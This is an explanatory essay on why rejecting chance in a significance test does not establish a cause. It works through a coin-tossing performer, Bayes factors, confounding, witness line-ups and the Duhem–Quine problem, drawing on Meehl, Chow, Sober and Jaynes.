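# Why Ruling Out Chance Is Not Enough: Auxiliary Assumptions and Rival Explanations in Statistical Evidence

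## What ruling out chance does and does not show

Researchers in medicine, psychology, physics and many other fields use statistical significance tests to compare an observed result with the results that a chance process would produce. If chance would very rarely produce a result that large, they reject it as the explanation. Rejecting chance does not establish what did produce the result, a problem that statisticians and philosophers have written about at length.

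Take a performer who claims to control coins by thought. He tosses a coin 20 times, willing it to land heads, and gets 20 heads. The *chance hypothesis* (many textbooks call it the null hypothesis) is the claim that a result came from a stated random process with nothing else at work. Here the process is 20 independent tosses, each with probability 1/2 of heads, so the probability of 20 heads is

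$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or a little under one in a million.

Every other exact sequence of 20 tosses has the same probability, including the dull ones with ten heads and ten tails in a jumble. A tiny probability therefore can't count against chance on its own. Tests get round this by ranking the possible results. The tester picks a quantity, in this case the number of heads, and works out how often chance would give a value at least as extreme as the observed one. The *p-value* is that probability, calculated on the supposition that the chance hypothesis and every other assumption of the calculation hold. Fifteen heads would have a p-value of about 0.02, because 21,700 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences contain fifteen heads or more. Nothing is more extreme than 20 heads, so the p-value there is simply 1 in 1,048,576. (A tester who counts 20 tails as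 equally extreme would double it.)

Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend translating every p-value into a run of heads that would be equally surprising. The conventional threshold of 0.05 equals 4.3 heads, barely more than four heads in four tosses. Twenty heads is far more surprising, so luck is a very poor explanation of what the performer did.

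### What else would give 20 heads

A coin with heads on both sides gives 20 heads every time. A performer with a practised toss that lands heads nine times in ten has about a 1 in 8 chance of 20 in a row. A careless or biased assistant could record 20 heads when the tosses were a mix of heads and tails. The performer could also toss for much longer and show only the best stretch.

The illusionist Derren Brown did the last of these on television. *The Derren Brown Coin Flipping Scam*, from the University of Cambridge mathematics education project NRICH, describes how he flipped a coin on camera for about ten hours until he got ten heads in a row. He then showed only the last ten flips and claimed to have influenced each one. The chance of success at the first attempt is 1 in 1,024, but according to NRICH the average wait is only 2,046 flips. To get *n* heads in a row, a tosser must first get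 *n* − 1 and then toss once more, and half the time that toss is a tail and the run starts again. The expected wait is therefore twice the wait for *n* − 1, plus two, which gives 2, 6, 14, and so on up to 2,046 for ten heads. For 20 heads it is 2,097,150 flips, or 24 days at one flip a second without sleep, so one person could get ten heads this way but would struggle to get twenty. A large group could do it much more easily. If 1,048,576 people each toss a coin 20 times, the chance that at least one of them gets all heads is about 63%, and a television producer could then invite only that person.

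All of these are *rival explanations*, which are accounts other than chance or the claim under test that also make the result probable. The two-headed coin and the edited film are cases of *tampering*, which is deliberate interference with the objects, the participants, the allocation or the data. A *biased procedure* is a way of tossing, selecting, measuring, recording or reporting that skews the result without anyone intending to deceive. An assistant who writes "heads" in doubtful cases because he expects heads follows a biased procedure. If he does so to help the performer, he is tampering, though the score sheet may be identical in both cases.

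Coins don't illustrate *confounding*, which is a difference between compared groups, other than the one under study, that affects the outcome. Suppose a hospital compares 400 patients who took a new drug with 400 who did not. Forty of the first group die and 80 of the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times. But the doctors had mostly prescribed the drug to younger patients:

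| Age | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 15 of 300 (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| 60 and over | 25 of 100 (25%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |
| All patients | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

Within each age group, the drug makes no difference. Age accounts for the whole gap, and nobody in this invented hospital has cheated or misrecorded anything.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

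The weakest conclusion someone could draw from the performer's 20 heads is "not chance alone." This means that the report did not come from 20 fair, independent, accurately recorded tosses with nothing else affecting it.

The *statistical alternative* is the claim that a quantity differs from its chance value, with no reason given. For the performer, it is that his tosses land heads more than half the time. This is a stronger claim than "not chance alone". If he picked his 20 tosses out of a very long session, the coin and the toss may both be fair. The statistical alternative would then be false, even though the report misrepresents what happened.

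The *target hypothesis* is the claim that a researcher wants the result to support, here that the performer's thoughts move the coin. If it is true, heads should come up more than half the time. But an excess of heads does not show that the hypothesis is true, because a two-headed coin would also produce one.

*Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) describes a test of whether a population's mean exceeds 12, using 100 measurements of a quantity that might be the concentration of lead in blood. With the spread Mayo and Spanos assume, a sample mean above 12.4 leads to rejecting the hypothesis that the true mean is 12 or less. A sample mean of 12.6 would have a p-value of about 0.001. If the model is right, that is good evidence of raised lead, but it would not warrant any specific causal explanation, because old paint, lead pipes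 and a nearby smelter would each raise the mean. Mayo and Spanos note that the two hypotheses in such a test divide the possible values of the mean between them, so rejecting one permits inferring only the other, which concerns the size of the mean and not its cause.

A laboratory instrument that reads high would give a sample mean of 12.6 with no extra lead in anyone's blood. In that case, even the statistical alternative would be false.

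### A p-value tests every assumption at once

The faulty instrument illustrates a general point that is central to the definition of the p-value in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016). Traditional definitions single out one hypothesis for testing and treat everything else in the calculation as known. Greenland and colleagues object that the calculation uses all the assumptions together and gives no special place to the hypothesis the researcher cares about. A small p-value indicates that the data would be unusual if all the assumptions were correct, but it does not identify which one is wrong.

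For the 20 heads, the set includes at least the assumptions that the coin has a tail, the toss favours neither side, one toss does not affect the next, the score sheet is accurate, and the performer fixed the number of tosses beforehand and reported them all. Philosophers call these *auxiliary assumptions*, meaning claims other than the target hypothesis that are needed to link it to the result. In *To Aid Scientific Inference, Emphasize Unconditional Descriptions of Statistics*, Greenland and Rafi (2019) add the competence and integrity of the researchers to the list, and name data tampering and fabrication among the possible causes of a small p-value.

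People often misread the p-value as the probability that chance alone produced the result, and conclude, for example, that there is one chance in a million that the performer was merely lucky. Greenland and colleagues call this "completely backwards". The calculation starts by assuming that chance acted alone, so it can't also give the probability that this assumption is true. The probability that 20 heads were luck also depends on how probable luck and its rival explanations were beforehand. A large p-value doesn't show that the assumptions are true either. The effects of a biased coin and a sloppy scorer might cancel out and leave 11 heads in 20.

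Greenland and Rafi recommend replacing "if this study is valid, the drug works" with "either this study is invalid or the drug works". The two sentences are logically equivalent, but the second explicitly mentions the possibility that the study is invalid. Their example is a study of medical records that found a 61% higher rate of autism diagnoses among children whose mothers had filled prescriptions for certain antidepressants during pregnancy. The p-value against "no association" was 0.0505, equivalent to 4.3 heads in a row from a fair coin. They argue that this result shouldn't be counted as 4.3 heads in favour of the claim that the drug causes autism. That would assume that only drug effects and random error contributed to the difference, when a study of records may also have systematic error.

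Demanding a smaller p-value guards better against luck but does nothing about the rest of the list. *Applied Statistics Requires Scientific Context* (Naimi, 2026) illustrates this with a placebo-controlled trial of tofacitinib, a drug for an inflammatory disease of the spine. Patients were not supposed to know which tablets they had, but the drug changes blood counts and liver enzymes and has recognisable side effects, so some may have guessed. The main outcome was their own report of improvement, which hope could inflate. Naimi doesn't show that this happened. If it did, no significance threshold would fix the problem, because any difference this produced between the groups would be real but would come from patients' expectations rather than the drug's effect on the disease. Likewise, if the performer tossed 40 heads in a row, the p-value would be about one in a trillion, but a two-headed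 coin would produce 40 heads as reliably as 20.

### Meehl's complaint and Chow's defence

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) observed that his colleagues tended to treat a very small p-value as a reason for confidence in their theory, although few would have defended this step openly. He argued that these theories had often passed only a weak test.

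Meehl argued that two groups of people almost never differ by exactly zero, because too many things influence any human trait for all of them to balance out perfectly. He and his colleague David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, covering 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. Of all the pairings between these variables, 91% were statistically significant. Suppose a theory predicts only which of two groups will score higher. If some difference always exists, a theory with no merit will get the direction right half the time. A small study may miss the difference, but as samples grow and measurements improve, the chance of a significant result in the predicted direction rises towards one half. Even a perfect theory could get such a result only twice as often. Meehl compared such a prediction to forecasting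 rain for 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days of the month.

He pointed out that greater precision has the opposite effect in physics. A physical theory typically predicts a numerical value, and better measurement narrows the range into which the result must fall, so a false theory is less likely to survive.

The Minnesota figures are strong evidence about people "as they come". Meehl granted that his reasoning is less convincing for experiments that assign people to groups at random, though he expected small real differences there too. The reasoning also doesn't apply well to the performer. Predicting more heads than tails over a million tosses would be the kind of prediction Meehl complained about, since real coins may lean very slightly one way or the other. But a worthless theory would be unlikely to pass a test that required 20 heads in 20 tosses. The rival explanations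 pass that test too, however, and a sharper prediction helps with this problem only if the rivals do not also make it.

In *The null-hypothesis significance-test procedure is still warranted*, Siu Chow, a psychologist at the University of Regina, defended significance tests as having an "important, though very restricted" role, which is to exclude chance influences as an explanation of the data. He rejected the premise that the chance hypothesis is always false. In his usage, the hypothesis describes what the data should look like if chance influences alone determine their pattern, and that can be true in a well-run experiment. This is a fair answer for experiments, but it does little for survey data like Meehl's, where the groups being compared were not randomly assigned.

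Chow relies on experimental design to rule out explanations other than chance. *What Statistical Significance Means* discusses a trial in which American physicians took either aspirin or a placebo every other day. Each group began with about 11,000 men, and there were 104 heart attacks in the aspirin group and 189 in the placebo group. The p-value is roughly as small as the one for 20 heads. Chow separates the clinical hypothesis (aspirin reduces the blockage of blood vessels by platelets) from the statistical alternative (a smaller proportion of the aspirin group has heart attacks). Significance supports the statistical alternative, but it does not show which non-chance factor was responsible. Researchers must therefore exclude the alternatives they recognise, partly through controls in the experiment and partly through further experiments of a different kind. If they discover a confounder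 afterwards, they need a new experiment to test it, and further statistics from the old one are not enough.

Chow complained that nobody had shown the two groups in the aspirin trial to be alike in diet, smoking and drinking. But the trial had allocated the men at random, so any initial imbalance in these habits was due to chance, which the p-value already takes into account. His worry that side effects might have revealed who was taking aspirin is stronger, because any resulting changes in behaviour would not be due to chance.

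Other psychologists disagreed about whether this modest role was worth defending. *Chow's defense of null-hypothesis testing* (Frick, 1998) agreed that the test is essential but disputed several of Chow's justifications for it. In the same set of commentaries, Gerd Gigerenzer objected that testing against chance gives researchers no incentive to work out what their own hypothesis, or anyone else's, predicts. He cited a study of whether children estimate the area of a rectangle by adding its height and width or by multiplying them. The researchers treated adding as the chance hypothesis, got a non-significant result, and concluded that children add. Gigerenzer argued that if they had written down what multiplying predicts, they would have seen that it fitted the data better.

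The two positions are compatible if researchers choose the experiment with rival explanations in mind. Suppose a stranger writes down a mixed sequence of 20 heads and tails and asks the performer to produce it in order. The chance of succeeding by luck is still 1 in 1,048,576, but a two-headed coin would fail at the first tail. A practised toss might still succeed, so the stranger should also toss the coin.

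## How rival explanations change the probability calculation

How much 20 heads should raise confidence in the performer's power depends on how well each explanation predicts that result and how probable each explanation was beforehand. Bayes' theorem combines these quantities.

### Comparing two explanations

The *prior probability* of a hypothesis is its probability before the result comes in, and the *posterior probability* is its probability afterwards. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed result if the hypothesis is true. For any two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and a result $E$,

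$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The last fraction is the odds between the hypotheses before the result, and the fraction on the left is the odds after it. The fraction in the middle, one likelihood divided by the other, is the *Bayes factor*.

The proof starts by writing the probability that $H_1$ and $E$ are both true in two ways, as $P(H_1)\,P(E\mid H_1)$ and as $P(E)\,P(H_1\mid E)$. Setting these equal, doing the same for $H_2$, and dividing one equation by the other cancels $P(E)$, which is usually the hardest term to estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) summarizes every version of the theorem as "conditional probability = unconditional probability × predictive power".

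In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, the philosopher Elliott Sober borrows an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A man owns two urns. In one, 2% of the balls are white, and in the other, 0.0001% are. His valet brings him one of the urns, and he draws a white ball. The probability of drawing a white ball from the 2% urn is only 0.02, so a significance test at the usual 0.05 threshold would reject the hypothesis that this is the 2% urn. But a white ball is 20,000 times as probable from that urn as from the other, so the draw is strong evidence for the hypothesis that the test rejects. Sober concludes that an improbable result can't count as evidence against a hypothesis until we specify an alternative and how probable the result would be under it.

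The chance hypothesis does badly by this standard too, since several alternatives predict 20 heads far better than it does. But the heads don't help us choose among those alternatives. A two-headed coin gives 20 heads with probability 1, and so does a mental power that always produces heads. The Bayes factor between them is 1, so the odds between them don't change. Someone who thought the two-headed coin 100,000 times as probable as the power before the show should still think so after 20 heads, or after 1,000.

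### Three explanations for 20 heads

With several hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, the posterior probability of each is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over the whole list:

$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E\mid H_j)}$$

Suppose the list for the performer has three entries. Rigging, meaning any tampering that guarantees heads, has a prior of 1 in 1,000. A power that always gives heads has a prior of 1 in 100 million. A fair toss has the remaining probability. These priors, and all the others for the performer below, are assumed to illustrate the arithmetic. Nobody has measured how often stage performers rig their coins, and there is no agreed way to assign a probability to the power.

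| Explanation | Prior | Probability of 20 heads | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigging | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Fair toss | about 0.999 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.00000095 | 0.1% |
| Power | 0.00000001 | 1 | 0.00000001 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |

The probability of luck has fallen from 99.9% to 0.1%, as we would expect from the tiny p-value. Almost all of the lost probability has gone to rigging. The power is about 1,000 times as probable as before, but it started so low that its probability is still only 1 in 100,000.

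Different priors give different posterior probabilities for the same tosses, even though the p-value stays the same. If someone trusts the performer enough to put the prior probability of rigging at 1 in 10 million, the posteriors are about 90% for luck, 9% for rigging and 1% for power.

The list is also incomplete. It leaves out the practised toss, the sloppy scorer and the edited film. Fortunately, one of the conclusions doesn't depend on completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that the posterior probability of a hypothesis can never exceed the ratio of that posterior to any rival's. The power is 100,000 times less probable than rigging, so its probability is at most 1 in 100,000, whatever else belongs on the list. (The *catch-all hypothesis*, that some explanation not on the list is true, raises harder problems for the other figures.)

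### Why more tosses stop helping

More heads would count further against luck, but they soon stop helping the claim that he has a power.

To see why, compare the power with its plain denial, "he has no such power". The denial covers both rigging and luck, so its likelihood is an average of theirs, weighted by how probable each is if the power doesn't exist. Call the probability of rigging in that case $e$. Then

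$$P(E\mid\text{no power}) = e\times 1 + (1-e)\times P(E\mid\text{fair toss}) \;\ge\; e$$

and since no likelihood exceeds 1,

$$\frac{P(E\mid\text{power})}{P(E\mid\text{no power})}\;\le\;\frac{1}{e}$$

If $e$ is 1 in 1,000, the Bayes factor for the power can't exceed 1,000. Five heads give a factor of 31, ten heads give 506, and twenty give 999. Another twenty heads would shrink the p-value a millionfold but add less than 1 to the Bayes factor.

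This ceiling stays fixed only because rigging guarantees heads. If a rival gives the result with probability $q$, the ceiling is $1/(eq)$, and $q$ may fall as the number of tosses increases. The practised toss has a 1 in 8 chance of 20 heads in a row but only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of 100 in a row, so a longer run does count against that rival.

The same ceiling applies in computing. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers the Rabin–Miller test, which cryptographic software uses to check that a number is prime. Each round of the test catches a non-prime at least three times in four, so after 64 rounds a non-prime should slip through with a probability of at most 1 in $2^{128}$, a common security target. But a memory error can flip a bit in the program. Gunn and colleagues assume that flipping one particular bit would make the program accept every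 non-prime, and they show how this could happen in a simple piece of code. They put the chance of that flip at about $2.6\times10^{-13}$ over a month in memory. However many rounds the program runs, the risk of accepting a non-prime can't fall below this figure, which is more than $2^{80}$ times the target. A pass can therefore favour "prime" over "not prime" by a factor of about 4 trillion at most.

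### Raising a probability without making it high

After 20 heads, the performer's agent could truthfully say that the evidence has made the power a thousand times more probable, and a sceptic could truthfully reply that the odds are still 100,000 to 1 against it. Both can be right because "support" can mean either raising a claim's probability or making the claim more likely true than false.

Salmon, in *Confirmation and Relevance*, traces the distinction to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who separated the "firmness" of a hypothesis, meaning its probability on the evidence, from an "increase of firmness". A result supports a hypothesis in the sense of increase if it makes the hypothesis more probable than before, and in the sense of firmness if the resulting probability is high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation counts anything above one half as high, while Salmon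 has in mind a number close to 1. Salmon notes that one piece of evidence after another could raise a hypothesis's probability while it levelled off at, say, 1/4. Similarly, every head makes the always-heads power slightly more probable, but its probability approaches 1 in 100,001 and never exceeds it.

Salmon also observes that one result can raise the probability of several incompatible hypotheses at once. The 20 heads also multiply the probability of rigging by about 1,000, and rigging was far more probable to begin with. A researcher who reports only that the data "support" the target hypothesis may therefore be right that it has become more probable, even though the probability of some rival has risen by the same factor.

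### When a striking result counts against the claim

So far, the 20 heads have at least raised the probability that the performer has the power. Suppose he instead makes a weaker claim, that his thoughts make the coin land heads 60% of the time, and this claim has the same prior of 1 in 100 million. If the claim is true, the probability of 20 heads in 20 tosses is $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000.

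Against luck alone this looks good for him, because 20 heads are 38 times as probable with the weak power as with a fair toss. But against the denial as a whole, which includes the 1 in 1,000 chance of rigging, the Bayes factor is

$$\frac{0.6^{20}}{0.001\times 1+0.999\times 0.5^{20}}\approx\frac{0.0000366}{0.001001}\approx\frac{1}{27}$$

His perfect score has cut the probability of the weak power about 27-fold, to roughly 1 in 2.7 billion.

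The probability of the weak power rises before it falls. After eight heads in a row, it is 3.4 times its starting value. The ninth head lowers it slightly, and by the fourteenth it is lower than before he started. Luck is the main rival at first, and each head is 1.2 times as probable with the weak power as with a fair toss. By about the tenth head, rigging has become as probable as luck. From then on, rigging is the main rival, and each new head is only 0.6 times as probable with the weak power as with a two-headed coin.

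The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked out a similar reversal in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of his textbook on probability. A warehouse holds boxes of widgets from eleven machines. Ten of the machines make one defective widget in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. An inspector picks a box at random and tests widgets from it. If the inspector considers only these two kinds of machine, every defective widget doubles the odds that the box came from the eleventh machine. If the first fifty widgets are all defective, the calculation makes it practically certain that the box has one defective widget in three. A sensible inspector would not believe this, because such a box should have yielded many good widgets.

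Jaynes's remedy was to add a third hypothesis, with a prior of one in a million, that something has gone badly wrong and 99% of the widgets are defective. At first it makes no practical difference, and the odds on the one-in-three box climb to about 10 to 1 after seven defective widgets in a row. Then they fall, and after eleven the third hypothesis is more likely true than false. Jaynes concluded, as a rule of thumb, that when the hypotheses are well separated in probability, each new observation changes the probability of any one of them roughly as if it were being tested only against its most probable rival at that moment.

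For the performer with the 60% claim, a less impressive score would have been better evidence. Suppose he had thrown 19 heads and one tail. A two-headed coin can't produce a tail, so that form of rigging drops out, and the probability of the weak power *rises* about 26-fold instead of falling 27-fold. (The practised toss would survive a tail quite comfortably, so he would still have that to deal with.)

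Suppose the list contains both versions of the power, with the weak one starting at 1 in a million and the always-heads one at 1 in 10 billion. Twenty heads make the always-heads version about 1,000 times more probable. But they also make the weak version less probable, and since it initially accounted for nearly all the probability that he has *some* power over the coin, that overall probability falls about sevenfold. Salmon, again following Carnap, warns that evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis without raising the probability of everything that follows from it. A researcher therefore can't assume that a result favouring one precise version of a theory also favours the general idea.

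### Witnesses who agree too well

Gunn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a model of police line-ups. In a line-up, a witness looks at a suspect among fillers, people whom nobody suspects, and tries to pick out the culprit. The model's error rates come from an earlier experiment with simulated crimes. When the culprit was present, 48% of the witnesses failed to identify him, so the model gives each witness a 52% chance of picking a guilty suspect. When he was absent, 80% of the witnesses still picked somebody. Dividing that evenly among six people gives each witness about a 13% chance of picking an innocent suspect.

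They then added a hidden failure. One line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, because the staff steer the witnesses towards him, or because he happens to resemble the culprit more than the fillers do. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect with probability 90% whether or not he is guilty. If the suspect is as likely guilty as innocent to begin with, and $n$ witnesses all pick him, then

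$$P(\text{guilty}\mid n)=\frac{0.99\times0.52^n+0.01\times0.9^n}{0.99\times(0.52^n+0.133^n)+0.02\times0.9^n}$$

| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Probability of guilt, no biased line-ups | Probability of guilt, 1% biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 91.5% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88.0% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 58.5% |

As more witnesses agree, the probability of guilt rises until there are three, never reaching 95%, then falls back towards its initial 50%. Even with a guilty suspect, all ten witnesses would identify the suspect in only about one in 700 sound line-ups, compared with about one in three biased ones. Biased line-ups are rare, but they still account for most cases in which all ten witnesses agree, and in this model they provide no information about guilt. Even if only 1 in 10,000 line-ups is biased, the peak moves only to five witnesses, and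 ten in agreement are still weaker evidence of guilt than three.

These numbers depend heavily on what Gunn and colleagues assumed about systemic failure. In their model, a line-up is either perfectly fair or severely biased, and the bias affects every witness. Bias is equally common for guilty and innocent suspects, and it makes witnesses equally likely to identify either. The 1% failure rate is also an assumption. Gunn and colleagues tried lower rates too, but they suspect that real failures are more common than those rates imply.

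A parallel example about the origin of a Roman pot relaxes this assumption in two ways, and both carry over to line-ups. If 80% of biased line-ups involved guilty suspects, the probability of guilt would settle at 80% instead of 50%. If witnesses in a biased line-up were still slightly more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one, the probability would fall and then rise again as more witnesses agreed, though the rise could be very slow. If they had a 95% chance of picking a guilty suspect and a 90% chance of picking an innocent one, it would take 55 unanimous witnesses to bring the probability of guilt to 95%.

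A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, objected that the paper's conclusion seemed to depend on an assumption of independence and that the paper had no data on police line-ups. The objection about data is fair for the failure rate, and a court shouldn't rely on the 93.8% figure. The objection about independence is weaker, because shared errors are what make unanimity suspicious in the paper's model. One commenter on the post pointed out that witnesses can err together without anyone doing anything wrong, because a single striking feature of the suspect's face could mislead them all. That is true, but Gunn and colleagues count an accidental resemblance as one of the causes of a biased line-up. How often such errors occur and how strong they are remain open questions. Another commenter doubted that real line-ups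 ever have enough witnesses for the effect to matter, but with a 1% failure rate it begins with the fourth witness.

### What excluding a rival buys

Lowering the probability of rigging can raise the upper limit on the probability that the performer has the always-heads power, but more heads can't. Suppose a stranger supplies the coin, examines it, tosses it and films the session, and these precautions lower the probability of rigging from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 billion. The prior probability of the always-heads power stays at 1 in 100 million.

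| Prior for rigging | Heads in a row | Power | Rigging | Fair toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.001% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 0.001% | 99.999% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 20 | 1% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 40 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |

With the precautions in place, luck is the leading explanation after 20 heads, and more heads would make it less probable. Another 20 heads, which made no difference without the precautions, now raise the probability of the power to about 99%. It can't get much higher, because the power is 100 times as probable as rigging and no number of heads will change that ratio. Jaynes similarly argued, in discussing the card-guesser Mrs Stewart, that readers will not accept such a power until deception is less probable than the power itself.

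Philosophers in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the eliminativist tradition, which runs from Francis Bacon through John Stuart Mill to Deborah Mayo, hold that a result confirms a hypothesis only if the result would have been unlikely were the hypothesis false. According to the encyclopedia, this view is most credible for experiments, where researchers can actively minimize interfering factors. The primality test can be protected in a similar way. Gunn and colleagues calculate that a simple parity check on the memory, repeated ten times a second, would reduce the monthly risk of a false acceptance to about 1 in $2^{108}$.

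Evidence other than the heads has to make rigging less probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Epistemic Advantage of Drawing on Well-Supported Auxiliary Hypotheses* gives a formula for including such evidence in the odds. If the man has no power and the coin is ordinary, 20 heads are very improbable. A sceptic can suppose instead that the coin has two heads, which makes 20 heads certain. But the sceptic must then multiply the prior odds against the power by the probability of a two-headed coin relative to an ordinary one, given everything else known about the coin. Suppose the prior odds are 100 million to 1 against the power. If the relative probability of a two-headed coin is 1 in 1,000, the odds favour the two-headed coin over the power by 100,000 to 1. If it is 1 in 10 billion, they favour the power by 100 to 1.

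Reducing the odds of rigging from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 billion means cutting them by a factor of 10 million, which is hard to achieve with a few precautions. If an honest performer always passes a check and a cheat passes it nine times in ten, the check barely changes the odds. If a cheat would pass only one time in a hundred, it takes four independent checks to reduce the odds that far. If the stranger is secretly the performer's accomplice, the checks on the coin, the tossing and the film will all be passed together, so four checks will reduce the odds no more than one would.

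## Which assumptions may be relied on, and whether the list of rivals is complete

The performer's odds depended on a list of explanations and on claims about the coin, the film and the stranger's honesty. Bayes' theorem provides neither the list nor the claims. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about how researchers can justify such claims and whether they can ever know that their list is complete.

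### Why a hypothesis predicts nothing by itself

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests one hypothesis in isolation. One of his examples was Léon Foucault's comparison of the speed of light in air and in water. Newton's theory, which treated light as a stream of particles, predicted that it would travel faster in water. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. But the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water acts on the particles, so a defender of the particle theory could give up one of those instead. Duhem concluded that at least one claim in the group was false, but that the experiment could not show which one.

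Dethier (2019), in *How to Do Things with Theory*, sets out the argument that every experiment tests the whole of science at once. The first premise is that researchers test a hypothesis when, and only when, they compare one of its consequences with the world. The second is that every premise in a derivation bears the same logical relation to the consequence. The third is that real derivations need the whole of science as a premise. Many philosophers find the third premise far too extreme, and Ariew, in *The Duhem Thesis*, complains that later writers credited Duhem with claims that fit the philosopher W. V. Quine better. It is much harder to dispute the modest claim that a hypothesis needs *some* auxiliary assumptions before it predicts anything.

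Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, sorted these assumptions into kinds and wrote the derivation of a prediction as

$$T\cdot A_1\cdot A_2\cdot C_p\cdot C_n \;\rightarrow\; (O_1\supset O_2)$$

$T$ is the theory. $A_1$ and $A_2$ are auxiliary theories, which may concern the subject matter or the instruments. $C_p$ is the *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") clause. $C_n$ covers the particulars of the experiment, such as who took part and what the experimenter did to them. The dots mean "and". If everything on the left is true, whenever $O_1$ happens, $O_2$ happens too.

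Meehl's example is a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. The experimenter falsely tells some students that they failed an exam, then scores the stories they tell in a psychological test for signs of wanting company. The auxiliary theories are that the stories reveal this wish and that the bad news makes students anxious. Meehl thought both were about as doubtful as the theory itself. The *ceteris paribus* clause is doubtful too, because a top student may be angry at the marker instead of anxious, and a weak student may not care. The particulars may also be wrong, because an enthusiastic assistant may unintentionally cut some stories short.

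If the prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions is false, but not necessarily the theory. Suppose the two auxiliary theories, the clause, and the particulars each have an independent 85% chance of being true. The chance that all four are true is only 52%.

A successful prediction leaves at least as much open as a failed one. Meehl (2003), in slides for a talk, listed "if p then q; q; therefore p" among the invalid forms of argument. Several different sets of assumptions can imply the same result, and a false theory combined with a false auxiliary assumption can even predict it correctly. Meehl worded the *ceteris paribus* clause for failures, as the assumption that nothing else pushes systematically against the predicted effect. To credit a theory with a success, a researcher instead needs to know that nothing else pushes towards the effect. If the assistant cuts stories short only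 for extraverts, introverts will seem to want more company whether or not the theory is true.

Meehl therefore required that $O_2$ be improbable, given $O_1$, if the theory is set aside. In a companion paper, *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), he wrote that a theory earns credit by predicting what would otherwise be a "damn strange coincidence". Setting the theory aside means considering everything else that might be true, not only chance.

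### Auxiliaries need support of their own

Elliott Sober argues that a researcher may use an auxiliary assumption only if there is a reason to believe it that depends neither on the hypotheses under test nor on the result. If the reason could depend on the result, anyone could make any hypothesis fit. Once the performer has thrown 20 heads, the statement "either he has no power or he throws 20 heads" is certainly true. Combined with the hypothesis that he has the power, it gives 20 heads a probability of 1. The same method would work if he had thrown 13 heads, or if the hypothesis were that the Moon controls the coin.

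Sober's main target was the argument that an intelligent designer made the vertebrate eye. To say how probable the eye's features are if a designer made it, we need to know what the designer wanted and could do. A defender of design can't say "the designer must have wanted eyes like these, because here they are". Nor can a critic say that a designer would never have made the panda's clumsy thumb, unless the critic has independent evidence about the designer's aims. (John Arbuthnot's argument from birth records, the subject of the next section, also needs an assumption about what God would want.)

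Maarten Boudry and Bert Leuridan object in *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* that the rule is too strict because it would also rule out everyday reasoning that is clearly valid. An archaeologist who digs up a bronze box full of gears, unlike anything she has seen, may conclude both that somebody made it and that the maker wanted to calculate something, though her only evidence of that aim is the box. Boudry and Leuridan think intelligent design is testable and that it fails because it conflicts with the evidence and does not unify the facts. Lutz (2011), in *Auxiliary Assumptions, Unification, and Intelligent Design*, replies that their counterexamples depend on misreading both Sober's criterion and the version of intelligent design Sober criticized, and that their looser criterion is trivial.

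Sober's answer is that the archaeologist knew before she found the box that people make gears and that rust and rivers don't. That is enough to favour a maker, and she can work out the maker's purpose afterwards. But the rule seems too strict as an outright ban. A believer who sees 20 heads and decides that the power must be the always-heads kind has done nothing illogical, as long as he gives that version the probability it had before the tosses. If that was 1 in 10 billion, the 20 heads multiply that figure. The mistake is to choose the auxiliary after seeing the result and then give the claim and auxiliary together the prior probability of the vaguer claim alone.

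Dethier has a different complaint, which is that Duhem confused what a researcher needs in order to derive a prediction with what she needs for the result to be evidence. Derivations need true premises, but tests often work with false ones. Seventeenth- and eighteenth-century expeditions tested Newton's theory of gravity against Christiaan Huygens's by measuring how long a pendulum had to be, at different places on Earth, to take one second for each swing. They converted the length $l$ and the period $t$ into an acceleration with the formula

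$$a=\frac{4\pi^2 l}{t^2}$$

which is false because it ignores how widely the pendulum swings. With swings of 30 degrees to either side, it is out by about 3%, far more than the 0.5% by which gravity differs between the equator and the poles. At 2 degrees the error is about 0.015%. Huygens told his experimenters to keep the swings small, and the false formula then did its job.

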